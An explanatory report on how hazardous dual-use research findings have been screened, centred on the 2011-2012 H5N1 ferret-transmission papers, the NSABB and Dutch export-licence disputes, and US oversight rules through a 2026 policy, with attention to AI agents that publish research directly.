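# Screening hazardous research findings when AI agents do and share the research

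## Dual-use findings and who has been able to hold them back

A dual-use finding is a research result that people can use both for benefit and for serious harm. A study of how a virus spreads between animals may help health officials catch an epidemic early, but it may also help someone start one. Engineers need to know about a new flaw in an encryption system to repair it, but thieves can use the same information until they do. Scientists publish by default so that colleagues can check their work and build on it, which causes no trouble for the great majority of results. For the rest, research funders, university committees, journal editors and government officials have had the authority to delay publication, cut parts of a finding or stop its release altogether. AI agents now do research and post the results on open platforms without having to go through any of these people.

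During the Cold War, "dual use" described research with both civilian and military applications, above all nuclear physics. Biologists took up the term in earnest after the anthrax mailings of 2001, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a report by a committee of the US National Academies. By then it referred to knowledge with both legitimate and malicious uses. Almost all of biology fits that description, so the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US advisory panel, identified a smaller class called dual use research of concern (DURC), which it defined as work likely to yield "knowledge, products, or technologies that could be directly misapplied by others" to threaten health, farming, the environment or security. The definition depends heavily on the word "directly". US policy used the DURC label from 2012 until July 2026, when the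 government replaced it with dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways.

### True information that does harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) described the more general concept of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. One of his examples is a burglar who learns where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. The same facts are harmless when known by a neighbour who waters the plants. The danger depends on who receives the information and what they want. People who screen research have to guess at both, which is one reason they disagree so often.

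Bostrom distinguished data hazards, which lie in specifics such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, which lie in a general notion that a capable person can develop alone. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible is enough to set others to work on it. For a burglar, the alarm code is data, while the news that the family is away until September is closer to an idea. Bostrom also described an attention hazard. An adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm, and anyone who points to a potent one shortens that search, even if the facts were already public. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to a potent one, so refusing to publish carries some risk.

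None of this amounts to a case for secrecy. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to proceed as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information far outweigh the harms. Withholding has drawbacks. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop at which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that scientists knew too little about the H5N1 bird flu then circulating in birds and cows because it had been so hard to study. Openness can also correct a false alarm. The 2017 National Academies committee noted a suggestion that two alarming papers from the early 2000s turned out to be less useful for misuse than they had seemed, and that nobody would have learned this without a wide technical readership.

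### From grant application to publication

A control point is a stage at which a person or body can stop, delay or alter a finding before others receive it. A conventional biology project passes through several. Suppose a virologist at an American university wants a federal grant to study an animal virus. She would be subject to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the administration released on 28 July, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research.

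The virologist's university review committee comes first. Before she applies for funding, she must attest in writing whether the project is, or could become, DGOF research. If so, she and the committee, which needs at least five members with relevant expertise, write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. At this point the committee sees only a plan, because there is no finding yet. It has no explicit veto, but a risky application cannot advance far without its assessment, and a university official must certify that the application is truthful. If the project wins funding after a federal review of its risks, the committee reviews it again at least once a year. If the work unexpectedly turns into DGOF research, the virologist must stop at once and tell the committee and the funder within 24 hours. This duty matters because it applies to what has happened in the laboratory, whereas most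 of the other rules apply to plans. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up committees that meet the new policy.

The funder receives the same plan, along with the researcher's attestation and, for risky projects, a full assessment from the committee. It sends those projects to a single independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The funder can then refuse to fund a project, and must refuse if it is DGOF research. It can also attach conditions to a grant, such as how the researcher shares information and whether she warns publishers before submitting a manuscript. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

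Funding is the strongest of the control points, and the 2017 National Academies committee judged that early intervention is likely to work better than intervention at publication. But a funder can turn down only projects whose risks it can foresee, and the threat of withholding money works only on people who want it. The U.S. Government "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, but the only sanction it mentions is that those that don't may have trouble getting federal money later.

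Journal editors see the finding itself, with methods and data, but they are the last to see it. Security review as a shared policy among journals goes back to January 2003, when a group of editors, scientists and officials met the day after a workshop at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. In the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), they agreed that some information "presents enough risk of use by terrorists that it should not be published", but acknowledged that they could not define it. Under the statement, if an editor concludes that the harm of publishing outweighs the benefit, the authors should modify the paper or the journal should reject it. The editors of *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* all signed. A few journals in the most exposed fields already had such procedures. Hagmann reported at the time, in *Scientific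 publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, that some observers saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed regulation.

Journal editors can refuse to publish hazardous findings but hardly ever have. Patrone, Resnik and Chin asked 127 chief editors of life science journals in 27 countries about biosecurity review, in a 2012 survey that the National Academies committee cited. Eleven had any experience of it, and none had ever rejected a paper on biosecurity grounds. *Nature* sought technical assessments of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none for risk. The American Society for Microbiology, whose journals are among the most likely to receive such work, had rejected none for risk by 2025, although it had asked authors for changes.

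These numbers may mean that very few dangerous manuscripts exist, or that editors do not recognise them, and nobody collects figures across journals that would show which. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan scientist and one of the NSABB's first members, leans towards the second explanation. He told the 2017 committee that neither reviewers nor editors have the training to identify such work. At the 2025 National Academies workshop he called the publication stage "way too late" and said that authors who meet a restrictive policy at one journal can try others until one accepts the paper.

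Government officials cannot easily stop a journal from publishing a hazardous finding. In 2005 *PNAS* was about to publish a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply when a senior official at the US health department objected by letter. The journal delayed the paper and its representatives met with the government, and then the Academy's council published it as originally accepted, with a commentary. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that year in an editorial quoted by the National Academies committee that officials can advise a journal but cannot order it to leave out a paper unless they classify the research. The US Constitution's protection of free speech limits them further, especially when the government did not pay for the work.

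The 2026 policy did not change export controls, which can still restrict some findings. The State Department controls information about the most dangerous weaponised pathogens, and the Commerce Department covers a much longer list of microbes and related technology. Neither department regularly reads manuscripts. Their rules apply when someone sends controlled information abroad or releases it to a foreigner, but not when two US citizens exchange it inside the country.

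Publication can also remove the control. Two lawyers, Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, explained to the National Academies committee that under the Commerce Department's rules a researcher may post unclassified, otherwise unrestricted results on the internet, and that those rules then no longer cover the results, however sensitive they are. Agreeing to keep results from general circulation can bring otherwise exempt research under control. A scientist who shares her data with only a few approved colleagues, some of them foreign, may therefore face legal duties that she would avoid by posting it for everyone. The State Department's rules are stricter about the internet, and in 2016 a federal appeals court let the department stop an American from posting design files for a 3D-printed gun.

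### Reviewing, redacting and limiting access

Short of killing a project, the people at these control points can check a finding, trim it or limit who receives it.

Pre-publication review means checking a finding for potential misuse before release. Publishers and editors who met at the World Health Organization in September 2025 described their current process in the WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*. Authors declare a concern, experts assess it, and difficult cases go to more senior people. This works only if a competent reviewer sees the finding while there is still time to hold it. The 2003 editors already knew that scientists also share results at meetings and by "electronic posting". A year later, a committee under the biologist Gerald Fink warned that by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, colleagues and conference audiences may have heard much of what is in it. Preprint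 servers, which post papers before peer review, have made this problem worse. Smith and Sandbrink (2022) pointed out in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* that some of these servers do no screening. Where review depends on authors declaring a concern, they must first notice the problem, and the National Academies committee found that most life scientists have little awareness of biosecurity.

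Redaction means publishing a finding with the hazardous details removed. Journals readily accept this in ecology, where an author may withhold the locations of an endangered species and readers can still learn that the population is shrinking. The method requires that the hazardous details be separable from the main message. In an idea hazard, the main message is itself hazardous, so removing details does little to reduce the risk. Even where redaction is possible, it damages the science. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies committee that removing key data or methods disables peer review and later research, and that his journal had decided in 2012, as a general policy, against doing so.

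Managed access is meant to repair that damage by giving the withheld details only to people who have been identified and approved. Campbell thought it infeasible. He asked who would hold the data, who would choose the criteria for seeing it, and how a university laboratory would keep it confidential. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, told the 2025 National Academies workshop that a tiered system would be fairly easy to build and that the harder problem was who should be responsible for it.

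Scientists already run such systems for data about human subjects, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, has proposed one for AI models used in biology. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) bases tiers of access on how risky the tool is and what type of access a user might receive. Any such scheme needs a body that can vet recipients, and it needs recipients who keep the secret. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that anyone can ensure such secrecy. "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control," he told the same workshop.

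### When agents post results directly

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as web search and program code, with little human direction. The person or organisation that runs it is its operator. An agent network is a group of many agents, run by different operators, that research, post and build on each other's results without a central director. One agent might post a conjecture, another operator's agent might test it in a simulation, and a third might combine the outcome with something posted a week earlier. The result might become public before any person has read the whole chain.

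Much of this work is done entirely by computation (in silico), where the conventional control points were already weak. The U.S. Government policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a listed foreign entity, but it does apply once someone proposes to make the resulting organism. Years earlier, Imperiale and David Relman of Stanford had observed, in discussing the 2005 milk paper, that this type of modelling usually comes from outside the settings that biosafety committees oversee, and from people who do not know the history of the rules.

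Funders and editors have power over researchers because researchers want grants and places in good journals. An operator who pays for the computing and has agents post results directly on an open platform may want neither. Whether the dangerous details can be separated from a finding's message depends mainly on the finding, whoever made it, though redaction may protect less if other agents can quickly work out what is missing. Holding a finding back also requires a reviewer who sees it in time and a body that can vet its recipients, and an open platform has neither until someone sets them up.

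## The H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that scientists first identified in people in Asia in 1997. It rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died by early 2012. In 2011 two research teams made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team, which submitted its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other, which submitted to *Nature*. The NSABB advised both journals to leave out the details, then reversed itself in March 2012, at least as much for administrative reasons as for virological ones. Both papers came out that year.

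### A funding review about laboratory safety

The US government had asked for this research. In 2006 the NIH convened a panel to set priorities for bird flu research, and the panel called for experiments on how the virus might evolve to spread between people. The NIH then commissioned several projects, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that its members paid close attention to biosafety, the prevention of laboratory accidents and infections. Concerns about deliberate misuse "didn't really surface", he said in *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, Scientific American's reprint of a May 2012 *Nature* feature.

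Dutch reviewers concentrated on safety too. The Dutch health minister, E. I. Schippers, described the project's history in a letter to parliament on 17 February 2012, which is in the lower house's file on bird flu, the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). Erasmus had discussed the project internally, the NIH had assessed it with outside experts, and the Dutch environment ministry had granted a permit for the genetic modification after taking scientific advice. American inspectors had visited the laboratory in February 2011. But the ministry's assessment had not considered whether the research was desirable or whether the results should be published.

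The reviewers could have known what to look for, because in 2004 the committee under Gerald Fink had listed seven types of experiment that deserve close scrutiny. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the NSABB, said that the flu projects fell under at least two of them. He said that anyone who thinks about adapting H5N1 to mammals quickly realises "that there is the potential to do something very dangerous". In 2007 the NSABB had asked the government for guidelines to help institutions flag such work at the start, but scientists resisted the extra procedures and little came of the request.

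Fouchier was aware of the problem, having sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, the prevention of theft and misuse. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped develop the code, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had used it when he started the project. In van der Bruggen's view, the code was meant to make people think and could not be used to determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable. Fouchier thought about it and concluded that he could go ahead.

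### The talk in Malta and the NSABB's advice

Fouchier announced his result, which he called "very bad news", at a flu conference in Malta on 12 September 2011, before any security review. Journalists reported that he said the virus spread as easily as seasonal flu, and one wrote that it had killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. In November he told a reporter from *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, collected these statements in *Science versus Spin* (2012) and noted that Fouchier did not dispute the alarming reports until February 2012, when he needed to calm people down. In Bostrom's terms, the idea was already public and only the data could still be protected.

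The manuscripts were already written when they reached the NSABB, and accounts differ on how they got there. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who was a member of the board, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that White House national security staff saw them and took their concerns to the health department, which then asked the board for advice. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a 2024 review, says that the journals' editors asked for the board's opinion.

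On 12 October couriers delivered the manuscripts to eight board members, with instructions to protect the contents and destroy them after the review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. They exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first "very uncomfortable" with redaction, which he saw as a slippery slope. He changed his mind after concluding from the evidence that others could copy the experiments without much difficulty, and said the members did not want "to put a recipe out there".

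The board settled on its advice on 21 November, and the NIH made it public on 20 December. The NIH's statement appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out "the methodological and other details that could enable replication" by people who meant harm. It also wanted the authors to explain the public health purpose of the work and the safety measures they had taken. The government said it was working on a way to give people with a legitimate need the missing details.

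The board's members had been unanimous and had never made such a recommendation before. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, Keim said the government had asked the board to review only six papers since its creation. Two of those, in 2005, described the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, and the board let them be published with some added text on the benefits. Keim later said he wished the members had spent more time on them.

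All of this was advice that the journals were free to ignore. Sandman pointed out that US law also left the authors free to post the papers on the web themselves, though he thought the career consequences would be "to say the least, daunting". So the board's influence depended on two scientists wanting good relations with their funder and a place in a leading journal.

### Nobody to run the access system

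*Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to redact the papers, provided that the US government developed a way to supply the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them, according to Butler in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. Fouchier and Kawaoka accepted the redaction under protest.

The condition was reasonable, but nobody could meet it. John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, and his collaborators had worked through a similar scenario about five years earlier and realized that the government would need a system for sharing such information with a vetted group. Steinbruner said they told the NSABB this, to no effect. In January 2012 Keim said that working out the distribution was "not our job" and suggested that it might fall to the health department. Kenneth Berns, another board member, later said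 in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on".

On 20 January the two teams and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They stopped experiments meant to make highly dangerous bird flu viruses spread more easily in mammals, and any work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. US agencies that funded or conducted such research said they would comply. About 40 researchers took part, and the pause lasted a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern*. The pause gave governments time to talk, but it applied to new experiments and did not settle what to do with the two finished manuscripts, which the journals were voluntarily holding back.

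The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February to look for a practical solution. They read the full and redacted versions of the two papers under tight security. According to the WHO's report, which the National Academies reprinted, they discussed who would meet the criteria for access, which organisation would apply those criteria, how the details would reach laboratories around the world, and whether anyone could keep them confidential afterwards. The participants saw no way to set up a system for restricted access quickly. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the information. They preferred full publication after a delay, which would allow time for a safety review and for explaining the work to the public.

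Some participants had a different objection, which no agency could have fixed. The teams had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. This is a problem for Casadevall's argument for redaction. If an experiment is easy to repeat, publishing the recipe is more dangerous, but leaving it out also achieves less. Redaction might still have slowed down less skilled people, but the participants in Geneva did not estimate how many there were or how long it would have delayed them.

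At the end of March, Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the NSABB that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. Redaction had helped trigger the export controls. *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that when the researchers agreed to remove details, their papers no longer counted as a full sharing of the data, and US and Dutch export controls took effect.

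The American plan to redact the papers also worried diplomats. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the WHO's member states had agreed on a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits in return. Indonesia and other countries where H5N1 was killing poultry had an obvious interest in the results, and to officials there, redaction sounded like a way to keep the findings from them.

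Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought the NIH should not have funded the research at all, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers and that restricting them would gain little. He did not say how many researchers. The official reviews alone had involved around 46 NSABB members and advisers and the 22 participants in Geneva, with a little overlap, not counting the journals' reviewers or the authors' colleagues.

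### The NSABB reverses itself

The Geneva meeting did not end the deadlock, because the US government still opposed full publication. Critics also questioned the choice of participants. Most were flu researchers, and Dutch ministers told parliament in a letter of 7 March, also in the Tweede Kamer file, that no experts on security or weapons proliferation had attended. The ministers wanted the security and proliferation risks assessed before any final decision.

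The NIH asked the NSABB to reconsider, and the board met on 29 and 30 March at the agency's campus in Bethesda. The members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence while about 60 officials and non-voting members looked on. They questioned the authors, received a classified briefing and heard unpublished data on how the virus was behaving in the wild. Collins also told them that selective access would not be available soon, which left them to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

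The NSABB's members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications. In *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority wrote that the data were "not immediately enabling", meaning that nobody could soon use them to do harm. The majority did not believe that the papers described a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also saw more benefit for surveillance than they had in the autumn, and feared that withholding the information would damage cooperation with other countries.

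The six dissenters read the same manuscript and called Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling". They thought his virus spread between ferrets and appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain it came from. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because he had worked with less virulent strains. The disagreement was factual, and the meeting did not resolve it. Keim, who would not reveal his own vote, said even the 12 were uneasy about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was.

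David Relman, one of the dissenters, said he had seen "no new data that for me diminished the evidence" that the virus spread between mammals. He also thought the process was unbalanced and complained that he had too little time to assess new results that had not been peer reviewed. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, complained more sharply in a leaked letter to the board and its NIH director, Amy Patterson. He wrote that the presentations had been one-sided and designed to favour publication. He added that Fouchier had disclosed further, even more worrying results at the meeting, and that the board would face the same problem again when Fouchier wrote them up. Patterson disagreed with his complaints.

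The board also had a conflict of interest, because the NIH had funded the research, managed the board, and funded many of its members. Michael Imperiale, who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that paid for the studies, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous". Ehrlich became convinced that the country needed an independent commission with its own staff and budget, where agencies would have only a limited role in discussing projects they had funded.

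Accounts differ on why the board changed its mind. In Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka credited a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. Ebright told the same reporters that the decision was practical, since much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that the members had come to see the research as less dangerous than it first seemed, but had also found, in Berns's words, that "they couldn't make redaction work". This mixed explanation fits the record best. Even after the vote, Keim and several other members said they would have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. The vote for full publication is therefore poor evidence that they had come to think redaction was wrong.

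Collins and the health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April, and *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. The board had urged the government to build an access system quickly, because it expected more findings that should go only to selected researchers. The government had released its first policy on DURC during the March meeting, and journals later published some papers with managed access to the details. Neither came in time to help Fouchier, who still could not legally send his manuscript to *Science*.

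### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government was the only one that tried to compel anyone. Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication but had no law that let them. According to a timeline hosted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the government saw an export licence as the only tool it had. European rules require a licence to send certain pathogens, including bird flu, out of the European Union, and the Dutch government held that this requirement also covered detailed information about the modified virus. It issued a licence, with strict conditions, so that a small group of health experts could discuss the findings at the Geneva meeting.

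CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* cites a Dutch newspaper report from March that Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for foreign trade, thought he could stop publication of the "recipe" by refusing an export licence. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," Fouchier said in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He did not want to set a precedent and was prepared to end up in court.

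Fouchier relied on an exemption for basic research. Van der Bruggen found his position "not so coherent", because at other times Fouchier had said that he was looking for ways to prevent bird flu or vaccinate against it. Scientists who stress a project's usefulness to win support will find it harder to argue to a regulator that the project is basic research.

Parliament debated the issue on 19 April, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012). Van Gerven, a Socialist member, called the export licence requirement scientific censorship and asked the government to lift its ban. Bleker replied that there was no ban on publication. He said the manuscript contained technology with possible military uses, so exporting it without a licence was forbidden, and that he would assess an application once Fouchier made one. Because the paper was going to an American journal,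 Fouchier still needed a licence to publish it there.

Four days later the government gathered thirty experts in The Hague, this time including specialists in security and weapons proliferation, along with representatives from Indonesia and Vietnam. Bleker later explained in the Tweede Kamer file that the meeting was meant to inform the Dutch decision, not to reach its own conclusions. Fouchier then applied for the licence under protest. According to Arms Control Law, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he had published without one.

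Bleker granted the licence on 27 April. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012) explained the decision to parliament in one sentence, citing the NSABB's favourable advice and the American government's acceptance of it. The only government with the power to stop the paper had therefore relied on the advice of a foreign panel with no such power. *Science* published Fouchier's article in its 22 June issue.

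Erasmus went to court anyway, to challenge the principle. On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges held that publishing without a licence would have broken European rules on the spread of biological weapons, and Fouchier said he was "stunned", according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Newscana's *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013), a reposted and openly scornful commentary, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. By that account, the court decided that making an airborne virus was a "practical aim" and therefore not basic research. Fouchier's techniques were already public, but the court treated his combining them to get a new result as new technology.

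In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether it was right. (UNODA's timeline gives the date as 22 June, and Arms Control Law gives 15 July.) The judges reasoned that Erasmus had nothing to complain about because it had received its licence, so the lower court should never have heard the case. The proceedings left open whether the research was basic and whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence, though the Dutch government said they had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen said that the common opinion was that researchers must still apply, and that anyone who objects should sue before applying.

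He also pointed to a gap in the rules. A scientist who publishes in a Dutch journal formally exports nothing, but readers around the world may have the paper within minutes. As far as he knew, neither court had dealt with this. It was also unclear how the rule applied to emails or conversations at a conference. The authorities were able to apply the licence requirement to Fouchier because they knew who he was and he had a manuscript to send to a particular place abroad. It would be much harder to apply to an unidentified operator whose AI agents post their results straight to the internet.

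Van der Bruggen and others at the Dutch academy of sciences had wanted a permanent commission that scientists could consult whenever a project became worrying. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that dual use involves more than exports and that both offices were part of the government.

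### The arguments over publication

Supporters of full publication argued mainly that it would improve surveillance. If health officials know which mutations make H5N1 more dangerous, they can look for them in samples from birds and respond early. The participants in Geneva expected this to help detect a potential pandemic strain sooner, and they thought the findings might also help develop vaccines and test other countermeasures.

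The dissenters on the NSABB doubted that the benefit would come soon. They wrote that viruses in nature may evolve differently from those in a laboratory, and that too much attention to the laboratory results could distract officials from the changes that matter. They also judged existing surveillance too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. These are good reasons to expect little benefit at first, but weaker reasons never to publish, because surveillance can improve.

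Replication was harder to argue about because it was what the board wanted to prevent. In January 2012 the board's members acknowledged in *Science* that scientists take pride in publishing methods others can repeat, but wrote that spreading these methods widely would not be "a responsible action". Their critics said that partial publication could hamper research meant to protect people from a pandemic. Managed access could have let approved laboratories repeat the experiments, and might have brought the two sides close to agreement. Redaction alone would have withheld the methods from those laboratories as well as from everyone else.

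The case for restriction began with the severity of the worst possible outcome. "I don't like to scare people," Keim said. "But the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous." He and his colleagues asked whether the findings could help someone cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. Some scientists answered that H5N1 was less lethal than the official figure implied. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts the virologist Peter Palese's argument that the estimate counted only severe cases and missed people infected without symptoms. Osterholm and a colleague replied that blood surveys supported a fatality rate of 30% to 80%. Even a 30% rate would be catastrophic if the virus spread like ordinary flu.

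Osterholm also stressed that publication is irreversible, saying several times that "you can't unring a bell." A journal can still print a paper it delayed by mistake, but it can't take back one it published. Ebright replied that most of the information was already out. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he told Butler and Ledford. He was probably right about these two manuscripts by March 2012. But his point supports checking such projects before they start, as he wanted, and is no reason to stop checking.

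People also disagreed about how much the papers would help an attacker. In a Dutch committee debate on 8 March, recorded in the Tweede Kamer file, Van Gerven argued that making such a virus took specialised knowledge and equipment, and that terrorists had more effective methods. Ormel, a Christian Democrat, answered that Fouchier himself had made it sound easy in the *New York Times*. Van Gerven guessed that Fouchier regretted saying so.

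Sandman thought that both camps were choosing evidence to suit their positions. Scientists who favoured publication tended to say that ferrets are a poor guide to humans and that many mild human infections had gone uncounted. Scientists who opposed it tended to say the reverse on both points. The two questions are unrelated, so one would expect many experts to side with one camp on the first and the other camp on the second, but he could find very few who did. Some supporters of publication argued both that H5N1 was not especially dangerous and that the papers were crucial for averting a horrific pandemic. If he is right, a review panel cannot assume that specialists in the field will give a neutral answer about how dangerous a finding is.

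It is hard to say who was right about the consequences. The majority had claimed only that the data might help surveillance, which is difficult to refute. More than a decade later, Gronvall complained about how little scientists knew of the H5N1 then circulating, which does not suggest that the papers transformed preparedness. The board feared a rare catastrophe, so even many years without one would tell us little about whether publication had raised the risk.

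## US oversight rules from 2012 to 2026

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the H5N1 papers only after the experiments were finished. Since then, US policy has moved the main decision from the manuscript to the grant application. The current policy, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, but it does not restrict most computational work and lets journals decide whether to review hazardous papers. If an AI agent without a grant designed something hazardous and posted it, the policy would not require anyone to check the design first.

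### From listed pathogens to review before funding

The first federal policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), issued in March 2012, required agencies to review the projects they funded for such research. It covered only experiments that involved one of 15 agents and toxins, including H5N1, and had one of seven effects, such as helping a microbe spread. In February 2013 the government released draft rules for universities and a description of how the Department of Health and Human Services would review certain H5N1 experiments before funding them, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

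The final university rules came out in September 2014. They required federally funded scientists to alert their institutions to possible dual-use problems in work on any of the 15 agents, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. The list made the rules easy to apply, because scientists could quickly tell whether a microbe was on it. But it omitted SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that had already killed hundreds of people. One university official told the Associated Press, in *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014), that she expected the government to expand the list eventually.

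A few weeks later the government stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it worked out a policy for them. The pause lasted until the end of 2017. That year the White House issued guidance on potential pandemic pathogens, meaning those likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. The health department then adopted a framework for reviewing projects that might enhance such pathogens before it decided whether to fund the work.

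All these rules depended on federal funding. In 2022 Boston University was criticized for a study that altered the virus that causes COVID-19. University officials said the study fell outside the rules because the government had not funded it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The NSABB, which was then drafting reforms, proposed reviewing work on pathogens that kill a small share of the people they infect but spread very easily, as COVID-19 does. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the board had also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

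In May 2024 the government merged the DURC policies and the 2017 guidance into one policy. It covered more experiments than the old rules but fewer than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pushed for tighter rules since the H5N1 experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would learn little about the risky projects. An opinion piece in the *New York Times*, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, called it the "clearest set of rules in the world" for this kind of science. But the piece also said that the policy did not apply to privately funded research and that the government still needed rules for computational tools such as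 AI.

### The 2025 executive order

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Two days after the order, the NIH announced in *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would accept no more applications for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The definition that the University of Maine reproduced for its staff describes this as research on a disease-causing agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". In June, the NIH said it would end support for DGOF research by foreign groups in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other DGOF research.

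According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts told *Science* at the time that the order's wording was so vague that it could stop low-risk studies with large potential benefits. The suspensions gave their criticism some support. About half of the 40 projects on hold studied tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute.

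The White House had promised new restrictions within a few months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a policy. The replacement policy came more than 14 months after the order.

### What the July 2026 policy requires

The earlier policies relied on lists of agents, and the U.S. Government replaced these with a definition based on risk. Research is DGOF only if it involves a biological agent, broadly a microbe or toxin, or a part of one, that can cause harm. It must also seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

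1. The agent becomes more harmful.
2. Immunity or a vaccine works less well against the agent.
3. The agent resists useful drugs or other countermeasures, or becomes harder to detect.
4. The agent becomes more stable or spreads more easily.
5. The agent can infect different hosts or tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to the agent.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

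"Mirror organisms", which scientists would build from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, count under the first outcome. The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", for example to public health, farming, the economy or national security. The policy's definition of those consequences explicitly includes information hazards.

The seven outcomes are almost word for word the seven effects in the 2012 policy. In 2012 they applied to 15 agents and led to closer oversight, but they now apply to any harmful agent and rule out federal funding. In the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director called this the first explicit prohibition of such research. The NIH commissioned Fouchier's project but almost certainly could not fund it under this policy.

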